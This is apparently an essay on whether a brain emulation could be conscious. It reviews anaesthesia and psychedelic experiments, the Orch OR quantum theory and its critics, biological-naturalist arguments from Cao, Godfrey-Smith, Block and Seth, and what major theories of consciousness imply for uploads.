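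The classic psychedelics, including LSD and psilocybin, activate serotonin receptors called 5-HT2A receptors. These receptors start chemical reactions inside the neuron that make it easier to excite, rather than acting as ion channels themselves. *Psilocybin for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease* explains that psilocin, the active form of psilocybin, excites the cortex's pyramidal neurons through these receptors. Psilocin also activates another type of serotonin receptor that inhibits the same neurons, but the excitation is stronger.

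Human experiments show that the 5-HT2A receptor is essential to the psychedelic experience. In *Changes in global and thalamic brain connectivity in LSD-induced altered states*, 24 healthy volunteers took a placebo, LSD, and LSD with ketanserin, which blocks 5-HT2A receptors, on different occasions without knowing which they were taking. Brain scans showed that LSD alone weakened the connections of regions that combine information and strengthened those of regions involved in sensation and movement. Ketanserin completely blocked these changes and the changes in experience. In *Ketanserin Reverses the Acute Response to LSD*, volunteers took ketanserin an hour after the LSD, and the effects lasted about 3.5 hours instead of 8.5. The review *Trip killers* reports that ketanserin did not make the body clear LSD any faster, so the experience ended early while the LSD was still in the body.

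Functionalists can explain all this by saying that receptors matter because they change how neurons respond to one another. An emulation that represented the receptors could include simulated LSD, which would change the simulated neurons' activity in the same way, and simulated ketanserin, which would change it back. On the functionalist view, the emulated person would have a psychedelic experience. But someone who thinks the chemistry matters in itself can say that the experience partly consists of the activated receptors, or the reactions they start. On that view, the emulated person would describe a psychedelic experience without having one.

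Ordinary drug experiments can't decide between these views, because the drugs change the brain's chemistry and its activity together. A drug that changed experience through chemistry alone would have to leave the activity unchanged. The person taking it would then say and remember the same things as they would without it, so no trial could detect the effect. The fact that nobody has found such a drug is therefore not evidence for functionalism.

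### Rousing a monkey that is still under anaesthetic

Researchers can partly separate a drug from its usual effects on brain activity by leaving the drug in place and restoring the activity another way. In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex* (2020), Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues did this with two macaques. They continuously gave the monkeys propofol or isoflurane, an anaesthetic gas, and kept them in a stable state for at least two hours. Then they passed small currents through a row of electrodes in the thalamus.

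When the electrodes near the centre of the central lateral thalamus delivered 50 pulses per second, the monkeys often woke up, or seemed to. They opened their eyes, blinked, reached out with their arms and reacted more strongly to a pinch on the toe. Slower and faster pulses did not work reliably, and even at 50 pulses per second only about a quarter of the stimulations clearly roused the monkeys. During the successful stimulations, neurons in the deep layers of the parietal cortex fired more, and communication between the frontal and parietal cortex became more like that of a waking brain. When the current stopped, the monkeys generally went back under just as quickly.

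*Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* extends the result to more drugs. Propofol, ketamine and the gas sevoflurane all changed the large-scale organization of activity in monkeys' brains in similar ways. Stimulating the central thalamus reversed these changes, but stimulating a different part of the thalamus did not. The drugs act on different receptors, so their common feature may be their effect on certain circuits.

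The drug molecules were still on the receptors when the monkeys roused. This is evidence against the simplest chemical view, that experience stops because the molecules are there. It fits well with the idea that anaesthetics work by disrupting activity, but it leaves many questions unanswered.

It is uncertain whether the monkeys had experiences. Redinbaugh and colleagues measured arousal by watching the monkeys move, but an animal might move without experiencing anything, or have experiences while lying still. Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022), in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, tested for awareness as well as arousal and reported that stimulation restored both. But *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* points out that Tasserie's team did not run the awareness test while stimulating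 the comparison site, so it is unclear how much the recovery of awareness depended on where they stimulated. When Bastos and colleagues (2021), in *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, roused monkeys from propofol, the signs of unconsciousness in the brain recordings only partly went away.

The more important limitation for emulation is that the current acted on living neurons, so it restored much of the chemistry of waking along with the activity. The experiments show that experience can occur while an anaesthetic is present, but not that it can occur without brain chemistry.

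### Quantum events in microtubules

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff think instead that anaesthetics work by interfering with quantum events in microtubules, which are hollow protein cylinders about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape and move materials. Their theory is called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR.

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. Penrose proposed that a superposition collapses into a single state by itself after a time

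t = ħ/E_G

where ħ is a constant of nature and E_G is the gravitational energy involved in separating the two arrangements of matter. Larger superpositions therefore collapse sooner. According to Orch OR, superpositions form across huge numbers of tubulins, the proteins that make up microtubules, and each collapse is a moment of experience. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, trace how the numbers have changed. In 1996 Penrose and Hameroff set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second, which required about 20 billion tubulins. In later versions t could be as short as a ten-millionth of a second. This requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in every ten thousand in the brain.

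The link with anaesthetics comes from the Meyer–Overton correlation, the observation that anaesthetics with very different structures tend to be more potent the better they dissolve in olive oil. This could mean that they all act on the same kind of oily site, which Hameroff thinks is a set of pockets inside tubulin. But the thalamic experiments suggest that drugs could also produce unconsciousness by disturbing the same circuits through different receptors. *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice* presents evidence that isoflurane also works partly through a calcium channel.

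The best-known objection to Orch OR is that a brain is too warm and wet for the superpositions to last. When particles in the surroundings bump into a system or feel its electric charge, they carry away information about which state it is in, and the superposition is lost. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how long it would take. He began with a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing, which puts about a million sodium ions in a superposition of being inside and outside the cell. One collision with any of the ions is enough to destroy it. If there are N ions and each has Λ collisions per second, the superposition lasts for about

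τ = 1/(NΛ) ≈ 1/(10⁶ × 10¹⁴) = 10⁻²⁰ seconds

Tegmark considered an electrical disturbance with about a thousand units of charge travelling along a microtubule. The nearest ion in the surrounding fluid would destroy a superposition of this disturbance in about 10⁻¹³ seconds, which is a million times too short even for the faster version of Orch OR.

Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, replied that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. In Orch OR, the separated masses are about the width of an atomic nucleus apart, not tens of nanometres. With this and other corrections, they calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and they suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might extend it to a tenth of a second. *Quantum Models of Mind* then pointed out that their reply was mistaken about the temperatures at which one of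 the formulas applies.

Experiments have not settled the dispute. When researchers shone light on microtubules in solution, the energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres along them, further than classical models predict. Isoflurane reduced the distance to 5.8 nanometres and another anaesthetic, etomidate, to 5.6, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, a paper sympathetic to quantum theories. This suggests that anaesthetics can affect a quantum process in microtubules. But the process covers less than the width of one microtubule, and Orch OR needs superpositions that extend across many neurons. The review *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no empirical support for long-lasting superpositions in microtubules at body temperature, and no demonstration that microtubules perform quantum processing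 in a living animal.

### Xenon isotopes and a cancer drug

Two animal experiments are often cited in favour of quantum theories. The first used xenon, an anaesthetic gas that barely reacts with anything. Its isotopes are chemically almost identical, but some have nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes the nucleus slightly magnetic. Li, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, divided 80 mice among four isotopes. Xenon is a weak anaesthetic, so they added a fixed dose of isoflurane. They then measured how much xenon it took to stop half the mice from turning over when placed on their backs.

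| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Xenon needed with isoflurane | Calculated for xenon alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15% | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16% | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22% | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23% | 105% |

The isotopes with spin were about 30 percent less potent. Li and colleagues suggested that their nuclei might take part in conscious processing and so partly counteract the anaesthetic. This goes well beyond the data, and there are less dramatic explanations. Smith, Zadeh Haghighi and colleagues (2021), in *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia*, proposed that nuclear spin alters a chemical reaction involving pairs of electrons. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, object that nobody has found such electron pairs at the sites where anaesthetics act. They propose instead that spin affects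 how easily xenon passes through biological molecules, most of which exist in only one of two mirror-image forms, so less of the gas would reach its target. Their mechanism does not need long-lasting superpositions or a quantum theory of consciousness, but they stress that every interpretation depends on whether the result can be reproduced.

The second experiment tested Orch OR's prediction that drugs which stabilize microtubules make animals harder to anaesthetize. In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues repeatedly anaesthetized eight rats with isoflurane before and after injecting them with epothilone B, a type of cancer drug. After the injection, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the ability to turn over. The researchers timing them did not know which rats had received the drug.

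But the sessions with epothilone B always came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have developed a tolerance to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain at most about 40 seconds of the delay, and some of their estimates suggested no such effect. However, four rats that never received epothilone B also became 69 seconds slower, although over a longer series of sessions. And when the researchers left out eight outlying measurements, the likely range for the drug's effect fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, which tolerance might explain.

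The case for some connection between microtubules and anaesthesia has since become stronger. Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study in mice broadly replicated the effect with different drugs, and Wiest (2025), in *Conscious active inference II*, says it "dramatically confirmed" the rat results from his laboratory. However, neurons use microtubules to transport the materials that synapses need, so a drug that acts on microtubules could change how neurons signal without any quantum effects. Khan and colleagues accept that their results may be consistent with classical theories, but consider the results better evidence for Orch OR because it predicted them and the classical theories did not. That successful prediction is a reason to take Orch OR somewhat more seriously, but the experiment did not measure any quantum effects.

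### What a computer could and could not calculate

Even if quantum effects matter for consciousness, that alone would not make emulation impossible, because ordinary quantum mechanics is computable. Given enough time and memory, a program can calculate how a quantum system changes to any desired accuracy. When the theory gives only probabilities, the program can select an outcome at random with those probabilities. The emulation would not predict what a particular brain will do, but Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation does not require that.

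If large superpositions were essential to how brains work, an emulation would probably have to run on a quantum computer, which can represent them directly. An ordinary computer needs 2ⁿ numbers to describe a general superposition of n parts with two states each, so for 300 parts it would have to store more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Small-scale quantum effects would be much less of a problem. If nuclear spin makes xenon less potent, for example, a modeller could give each isotope its measured potency and ignore the spins.

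Copying a particular person might be harder. Under quantum mechanics, no one can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state while keeping the original. There is no good evidence that a person's memories depend on such states, but if they did, nondestructive uploading could not copy them exactly.

Penrose's own view is a more serious threat to emulation. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues, 2025) explains that Orch OR assumes consciousness comes from events that no computable process can reproduce. On this view, neither an algorithm nor chance alone determines the state that results from a collapse. A quantum computer would not help, because it can compute only what an ordinary computer could compute with enough time. If Penrose is right, no program could be a functional isomorph of a brain, however detailed the program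 was.

Penrose believes in non-computable physics because of an argument from mathematics. Suppose that F is a set of rules that captures everything a mathematician can reliably prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if F never leads to a contradiction and is powerful enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement G that F cannot prove. Penrose argues that the mathematician can see that G is true, and so must be doing something that F does not capture. Because the same argument applies to any set of rules, he concludes that human understanding isn't a computation. All the established laws of physics seem to be computable, so he looks for a non-computable process in the collapse of quantum states, which physicists do not fully understand.

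The usual reply is that the mathematician can see only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that too. To know that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. But if F described a human mathematician's brain, it would be far too complicated for anyone to check, and mathematicians sometimes contradict themselves. This reply seems right. Without the Gödel argument, there is little reason to think that brains do anything non-computable. Penrose's formula for t doesn't provide a reason, because it gives the time of a collapse and not the result.

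Orch OR would count against uploads being conscious even if all its physics were computable. If each moment of experience is a real gravitational collapse, a program that calculated the collapses would not have experiences, because calculating a collapse does not make one happen. But the collapses would not have to happen in living cells. A machine with no metabolism or neurons might be conscious if its own parts went through the right kind of collapse.

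## Could consciousness require living tissue?

Most people who think an emulation would lack some biological ingredient of consciousness point to ordinary features of living things rather than to quantum collapses. Their examples include the chemistry of synapses and metabolism, the chemical reactions by which cells get energy and rebuild themselves. But they often don't make clear which feature matters, or why no computer could have it.

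Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, divides biological naturalists into two groups. Some think that computers like today's can never match certain abilities that consciousness requires, perhaps because those abilities depend on metabolism. Others think that a computer might behave like a conscious person or frog, with the same broad mental capacities, such as long-term memory and the ability to pick out objects by sight, but still feel nothing because it lacked the right small-scale processes. The builders of an emulation might notice if it lacked the necessary abilities, because it wouldn't work properly, but an emulation that lacked only the right small-scale processes could work perfectly and have no experiences.

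### Can anything but a neuron do a neuron's job?

Functionalists usually assume that different materials can perform the same mental functions. In 1967 Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that some psychological states had different physical bases in different creatures. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that this now looks much less likely. A part's function limits what it can be made of, and neuroscientists have found that neurons do a great deal besides sending spikes.

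One of Cao's examples is nitric oxide, a small molecule that neurons use as a signal. Most transmitters bind to receptors on the outside of a cell, but nitric oxide passes through membranes, so it spreads in every direction and can affect cells that have no synapse with the neuron that made it. If surgeons replaced one of those cells with a chip, sensors at the old synapses would miss the nitric oxide. The chip would need detectors in so many places that Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, calls the number infeasible. It would also have to release nitric oxide whenever the original neuron would have, and let other nitric oxide pass through as the neuron did. Cao adds that a neuron's inputs can change how it responds later, so the chip would have to change in the same way.

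Other molecules pose similar problems. Cells use ATP to carry energy, for example, but neurons and glial cells also use it as a signal. A chip with its own power supply would not need ATP as fuel, but would still have to handle it as a signal. Cao thinks evolution has tangled the brain's metabolism and information processing together so thoroughly that perhaps only something very like a neuron could do everything a neuron does. She points out that although a brain's pinkish-grey colour has no function, probably no one could build a working duplicate from green materials.

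This is an objection to the assumption that silicon isomorphs are possible. It does not refute organizational invariance, as Cao says herself, because that principle is only about systems with the same organization. But if Cao is right, the fading qualia argument does not apply to real chips, because they would not perform the neurons' functions.

Nitric oxide is a bigger problem for gradual uploading, where chips among living cells would have to detect the real gas, than for a complete emulation. An emulation only has to calculate how much nitric oxide there would be in each place and what it would do there. Diffusion smooths out differences between neighbouring points, so one concentration for each small block of tissue might be enough, which is roughly the detail of level 6 on Sandberg and Bostrom's list. Cao doubts that calculation can solve the problem in general, because simulating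 one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computing, and a simulation that is possible in theory may be impossible in the time and space available. This objection would be decisive if an emulation had to track individual proteins, but nobody has shown that it does.

Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, reaches a conclusion close to Cao's by considering what happens inside cells. Metabolism takes place in water at a scale of nanometres, where water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second. The working parts of a cell are too weak to resist these collisions, so they function by biasing random movements in useful directions. A cell's activity also changes the cell itself, so a neuron may respond differently to the same stimulus the next time. Engineers design computers to avoid such changes unless a program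 calls for them.

Godfrey-Smith accepts that a robot could really perceive, learn and remember, in a broad sense of those words. But it would do so differently in detail, and he sees no reason to expect its experiences, if it had any, to be like a person's. In a later talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds* (2023), he added that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate does not really make sense. If some process takes a millisecond longer in the duplicate than it did in the brain, he thinks there is no answer to whether the duplicate is still perfect, because functional similarity is a matter of degree. As chips replaced a person's neurons, experience might change, "First a little, then a lot," as small differences in timing and behaviour added up.

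Chalmers replies that a duplicate is good enough if its errors stay within the range of the brain's own noise, as Sandberg and Bostrom also think. Godfrey-Smith discusses this reply in his notes to the talk. He answers that this test covers only one operation at a time, whereas a brain keeps changing its own rules as it works, so differences accumulate. That is true, but the effects of noise accumulate too. Two living copies of the same brain would also drift apart, and neither would stop being conscious. The differences would be more worrying if they led the emulation into a state that noise would never have produced in the brain.

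Small differences in function also don't imply large differences in experience. Godfrey-Smith himself says that an extra millisecond would change someone's experience only slightly, and that his point about duplicates does not rule out reproducing everything important on an ordinary computer. He and Cao have weakened an argument that uploads would be conscious, but they haven't shown that uploads would not be.

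According to Schwitzgebel, a biological naturalist who thinks computers lack a necessary ability has to show that consciousness requires it and that ordinary computers could not realistically have it. Most of the abilities that scientists have proposed, such as monitoring one's own mental states, look like things a computer could do. If frogs are conscious, the biological naturalist also has to say that computers will never have an ability that even frogs have.

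Cao and Godfrey-Smith can answer that the important functions are much finer-grained than anything visible in a frog's behaviour. They would then have to say which functions matter, and machines might have those too. According to *Minds, machines, and molecules*, some existing machines already meet Godfrey-Smith's proposed criteria, which concern the scale, surroundings and randomness of the activity inside cells. Rosenberg (2018) argues in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that metabolism, by its nature and especially because it is divided into modules, cannot explain experience in the way Godfrey-Smith hopes.

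### What might the chemistry add?

Searle held that a program cannot gain the brain's causal powers just by copying its activity. This view does not depend on whether isomorphs are possible. But he never identified those powers, so nobody can check whether a computer has them.

Block distinguishes a role, a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the mechanism that carries it out. Electronic circuits, relays and gears can all realize the role of adding two numbers, and most people would say it doesn't matter which one does the sum. Block suspects that the mechanism might matter for consciousness. In a 2026 podcast interview, he told the physicist Sean Carroll that he considered this possibility as plausible as computational functionalism, but did not have strong evidence for it.

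The mechanism Block has in mind is the constant conversion between electrical and chemical signals at synapses. An emulation would calculate the result of each conversion without converting anything. Block says that neurons using different ions from the brain's might work just as well. A machine with artificial electrochemical synapses might therefore satisfy him, even without living tissue.

It is hard to see what this conversion would contribute to experience. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block's 2025 paper considers inhibition and learning. Chemical synapses let neurons inhibit one another, but Block admits that some electrical synapses do too. Brains also need chemical synapses to learn, but computers learn without them. SelfAwarePatterns adds that every realizer has its own causes and effects, so it plays a role at a lower level, which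 a sufficiently detailed emulation would also copy. Block replies that these levels must eventually end in something that isn't computation. He may be right, but he would still need to show that experience depends on that final level.

Godfrey-Smith sympathizes with Block but suggests a more mundane reason why brains mix electrical and chemical signals. A brain that only broadcast chemicals would be slow, while one whose cells were all joined by direct electrical connections would be fast but might be hard to rewire through experience. Brains may use electrochemical signalling just because it is both fast and adaptable, which doesn't explain why it would feel like anything.

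Godfrey-Smith thinks the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms combine with signals at synapses to produce experience. He describes an experiment in which Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies two objects flickering at different rates. Flies normally attend to the larger object, but the researchers trained them to associate the smaller one with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit. The flies then attended more to the smaller object, and a rhythm of 20 to 30 cycles per second in their brains synchronized with its flicker. Similar rhythms accompany attention in human brains, which are built very differently. These rhythms also affect the brain as a whole, which Godfrey-Smith thinks could explain why sights, moods and bodily feelings come together in a single experience.

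Godfrey-Smith says that a conscious machine would need real rhythms of this kind, not just a model of them, although it might not have to be alive. The fly experiment shows that the rhythm goes along with attention, but an emulation of the fly would have a corresponding rhythm in its numbers, so the experiment does not support that requirement. Block has also asked why flickering electric lights don't have obvious effects on people's experience if rhythms matter so much. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it.

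In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) reviews the case for a biological theory of consciousness and finds it "very much alive", though extremely underspecified. One of the arguments he takes from Block relies on an experiment by George Sperling. Volunteers briefly saw three rows of four letters. When asked to report as many letters as possible, they managed three or four. But when a cue given after the letters had disappeared told them which row to report, they could name three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. So they seem to have seen all twelve letters, although they could report only a few. If people experience more than they can report, then consciousness is not the same as making information available for report.

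Some philosophers dispute this interpretation, but even if it is correct, it counts against only some kinds of functionalism. Some activity in the volunteers' brains allowed them to see the other letters, and an emulation would reproduce the organization of that activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the activity has to be biological.

Mandelbaum also emphasizes neuromodulators, which can change how neurons work, and people's moods, without changing the wiring. He concludes that functionalists who hoped to copy a mind from its connectome can either accept a biological theory or say that the functions that matter are below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below. He calls the second view subneural functionalism and thinks it may be the functionalist's best response. On this view, an upload could still be conscious, but if the right level turned out to be single molecules, nobody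 could make a conscious one for a very long time.

### Seth's argument from staying alive

Seth gives the most developed argument that consciousness depends on life. Like Milinkovic and Aru, he begins by doubting that brains have enough energy to keep software separate from hardware. Computers can do this only by using energy to correct small errors, so that every 1 stays a 1. If brains compute at all, he thinks, they probably do what the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, which cannot be separated from the hardware that runs it.

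Next, Seth points out that neurons, like other living cells, maintain themselves by continually rebuilding their own parts and the membrane around them. They do this while processing signals, and the two jobs can overlap. A spike that appears to be a signal to other cells may also help maintain the neuron. Seth cites Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), who found that some spikes help protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen.

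Seth then connects this upkeep to experience. He believes that what people perceive is the brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain predicts the signals, compares the predictions with what arrives, and uses the errors to improve its guess. It also makes predictions about the inside of the body, such as its blood pressure. These predictions serve mainly to control the body. If the brain predicts a healthy blood pressure and the signals don't match, it can act on the body to make the prediction come true. Seth thinks that emotions and moods come from these predictions about the body. This would explain why they feel good or bad, since they concern how well the body is doing.

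Seth then uses the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle to extend the story down to single cells. Anything that stays alive has to remain in the small range of conditions in which it can survive, and so has to avoid signals that would be very surprising for a creature of its kind. It cannot measure surprise directly, but it can reduce a quantity called free energy:

F = −ln p(s) + D

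Here p(s) is the probability of the sensory signals s according to the system's model of the world, so −ln p(s), the surprise, is large when the signals are improbable. D measures how far the system's guess about the causes of the signals is from the best possible guess. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. The system can reduce F by improving its guess, which is perception, or by acting so that it receives the signals it expects. Seth suggests that this free energy and the free energy that drives metabolism are in some sense the same thing, though he notes that researchers disagree about how to understand the connection. If he is right, the process behind conscious perception extends down to cells keeping themselves alive, and no level beneath it is merely hardware. He concludes that an artificial system would probably have to be alive to be conscious, though not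 necessarily made of carbon.

Seth admits that the argument isn't conclusive. He also distinguishes the claim that consciousness depends on living material from the weaker claim that we can understand human experience only by remembering that humans are living organisms. The weaker claim is easy to accept, and it doesn't rule out conscious uploads. For example, fear might feel as it does because our ancestors had bodies to protect, but an upload could inherit that feeling.

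The stronger claim depends on the overlap between processing signals and staying alive. But this overlap shows only that evolution never separated the two, not that they are inseparable or that experience depends on staying alive. Seth's explanation of why emotions feel good or bad also depends on the purpose of the brain's predictions, not on what carries them out. An emulation connected to a body, even a simulated one, would make predictions for the same purpose.

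Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's biological approach but thinks it should not be based on prediction. A male funnel-web spider could minimize surprise by staying in his den, where he can live for years, but he has to go out and face all kinds of uncertainty to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether the timing was right, so better timing cannot make their future sensations more predictable. Godfrey-Smith concludes that animals perceive in order to act, and that prediction serves action, not the other way round.

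Seth had already answered a similar objection by saying that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. This explains why a hungry animal leaves its den to find food, but it explains the spider's behaviour less well, because the spider was in no danger at home. Seth could give up the idea that all behaviour reduces surprise and still hold that experience is shaped by predictions about the body, but he would then lose the single principle that was supposed to connect experience to the metabolism of cells.

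In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner asks whether the properties Seth describes are unique to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing in AI, build chips that work continuously instead of in digital steps, and make robots that act in the world. Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind. If such properties are enough for consciousness, some artificial systems may soon have it. Biological naturalists could avoid this conclusion by choosing whichever properties machines still lack, but then they would have to revise their theory each time engineers built a machine with those properties.

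Kleiner suggests a definition that avoids the problem. Biological naturalism, on this definition, is true if fitting a formal description, of any kind, is never what makes an organism able to feel pain. Engineers need some formal description of whatever they build, so they could not make a system conscious by building it to the right design. This would rule out conscious emulations. But the definition is only a claim about what consciousness is not, and it gives no reason to believe that no such description exists.

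### Could an emulation include the metabolism?

If upkeep matters, the builders of an emulation could try to include it. A model at level 6 or below would represent much of each neuron's metabolism. In a detailed enough model, simulated neurons would burn simulated sugar, repair their simulated membranes and die if their supplies ran out. They could also belong to a simulated body that had to eat. On a functionalist view, this emulation would have whatever organization Seth thinks is important.

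Simulating a body along with the brain would not satisfy Seth. He distinguishes simulating a process from implementing it, and says that metabolism, like digestion, involves real materials by definition. Simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet. The computer would depend on outside power and repairs, and would keep working if the simulated body starved. Engineers could program it to erase the emulation when the simulated body died. The emulation's survival would then be at stake, but the computer still would not be rebuilding its own parts.

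A robot that had to find its own electricity would be closer to a living thing. Seth accepts that it might regulate itself in a real though non-biological way, but it would not produce itself as a cell does. He thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or more like living things, so a machine made from artificial cells would be a better candidate than a program.

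Seth also allows that properties which seem to belong to living material might turn out, at a finer grain, to be patterns of organization among smaller parts. This helps the functionalist, because an emulation could in principle copy those patterns. Seth says life would still matter, since the patterns would be what makes something alive. But he would need a reason why copying them in a computer was not enough, and the reason he gives, that computation may not be sufficient for consciousness, is the point in dispute. Adding metabolism to an emulation would therefore answer the complaint that it leaves out something the brain does, but no amount of extra detail would satisfy someone who thinks that only real chemistry counts.

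### Is living matter special?

Chalmers replied to Block that brain cells seem no more likely to have a headache than the population of China. The same reply applies to metabolism. Nobody can see why burning sugar or converting electrical signals into chemical ones should feel like anything, and the same is true of switching transistors. Block told Carroll that he likes to give his students a short story in which silicon beings discover humans and cannot believe that meat can think. Mandelbaum doubts that the biological theory explains how physical activity could be experience any better than its rivals do.

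Godfrey-Smith thinks cells seem an unlikely basis for consciousness partly because people picture them as tiny machines. In 1714 Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine to the size of a mill and walking inside. He would see parts pushing one another and nothing that explained perception. Godfrey-Smith points out that the inside of a cell is nothing like a mill, and that people have no reliable intuitions about what a storm of charged molecules can do. He doesn't treat this as evidence that such a storm can feel. This lack of intuition also doesn't favour cells over chips, since few people have reliable intuitions about electrons in silicon.

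Seth hopes that the mystery will shrink as scientists learn to explain and predict particular features of experience from features of living bodies, much as biologists gradually stopped finding life mysterious. This could happen, and it would make a biological theory more credible. For now, Chalmers's reply shows that the strangeness of conscious silicon is a poor reason to rule it out, but cells may still have an ability to produce consciousness that chips lack.

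Schwitzgebel and Pober's argument from alien life gives a reason to think that consciousness does not depend on one particular chemistry. They argue that we should accept that most intelligent aliens are conscious, even if they have none of our amino acids, because otherwise we would be making humans suspiciously special. Schwitzgebel uses this argument to shift the burden of proof to anyone who accepts that such aliens are conscious but still excludes computers. They need to explain why one difference in material matters and the other doesn't.

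The argument is most effective against theories that tie consciousness to a narrow feature of Earth's animals, such as serotonin. Its effect on Block's theory is less clear. If brains on Earth use electrochemical signals only by accident, many aliens will do without them, and Block will have to say that those aliens feel nothing. But if Godfrey-Smith is right that mixing electrical and chemical signals is close to inevitable in a complex brain, most intelligent aliens may use both too.

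Seth can answer more simply, because every alien that evolved would be alive. Godfrey-Smith argues that metabolism may be able to start only among molecules in a liquid, at about the scale where it happens on Earth. If so, evolved aliens would share a good deal with us that a computer lacks. The argument about aliens would threaten Seth's view if some of the species were machines whose makers had died out long ago. But a biological naturalist would doubt that those machines were conscious for the same reason they doubt that an upload would be. This would not make humans special, since all the living species would still be conscious.

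Schwitzgebel has another objection to the view that a computer could match a person's abilities and feel nothing. Suppose a person and a machine both learn, talk about themselves, cooperate and give up small pleasures for distant goals. If only the person is conscious, consciousness seems to have no important psychological function. Schwitzgebel finds this possible but unnatural, and thinks people who believe it should argue for it.

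A biological naturalist can reply that consciousness might serve an important function in people while something else serves it in the machine, much as a car gets around without legs. This reasonable reply also suggests why evolution might have produced consciousness even if an unconscious mechanism could have done just as well. Natural selection could work only with living cells, and if activity in those cells happens to feel like something, animals would have become conscious.

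Mandelbaum thinks that an upload without experiences might never do anything, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and an upload that felt nothing might have no desires to act on. A copy based only on a connectome may have this problem, since it would leave out much of the chemistry behind motivation. But a faithful emulation would reproduce the brain activity that makes a hungry person walk to the kitchen, so its simulated or robotic body would go there too. Someone who thinks that desire requires living tissue could say that the upload did not really want the food, but they could not tell this from its behavior.

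## What do theories of consciousness say about an emulation?

Neuroscientists have proposed many theories about which processes in the brain produce experience. Few of these researchers had emulations in mind, but each theory identifies a process that would or would not occur in a computer running one. The table shows what five of the main theories imply about an emulation that accurately reproduces a brain's functional organization and runs on an ordinary computer.

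| Theory | What makes a brain state conscious | Would the emulation be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | The brain broadcasts the information widely | Yes |
| Higher-order theories | The brain represents itself as being in that state | Yes |
| Recurrent processing theory | Later sensory areas send signals back to earlier ones | Unclear |
| Electromagnetic field theories | The brain's electromagnetic field unites the information | No |
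| Integrated information theory | The physical system affects itself as a whole | No |

Penrose and Hameroff's quantum theory also implies that it would not be conscious, and Seth's view implies that it probably would not.

### Workspaces and self-monitoring

According to global workspace theory, most of the brain's work is unconscious. Specialized processes recognize faces, interpret sentences and control movements at the same time, with little access to one another's results. Information becomes conscious when a network of neurons with long-range connections amplifies it and broadcasts it across the brain, so that the person can remember it, describe it and use it to plan. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, calls this sudden amplification "ignition".

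An accurate emulation would do all this in its program. When simulated neurons recognized a face, their activity could spread through the simulated workspace to the neurons responsible for memory and speech. The theory defines the workspace by what it does with information, so it gives no reason to require living cells. In a 2014 book quoted by Mogensen, Dehaene wrote of such simulations that he saw "no reason why they would not lead to an artificial consciousness".

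Higher-order theories say that a person consciously sees an object only if their brain represents the object and also represents itself as seeing it. This would explain why some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can point to objects there when asked to guess. Their brains have the first representation but lack the second. An emulation of a healthy person would include both, so it would meet this requirement. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* counts Hakwan Lau, a leading defender of this approach, among those open to conscious machines. Attention schema theory explains awareness as the brain's simplified model of its own attention, which an emulation would also include.

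If any of these theories is right, consciousness might survive many errors in an emulation's fine detail, because a fairly crude copy could still broadcast information or monitor itself. The errors might change what the emulation remembered or felt without ending its experience.

But these theories must be claims about organization, as most of their defenders intend, to imply that an emulation would be conscious. Mogensen's neural holism also ties consciousness to coordinated activity across the brain, but it requires neural tissue. Recordings from living brains fit both views equally well.

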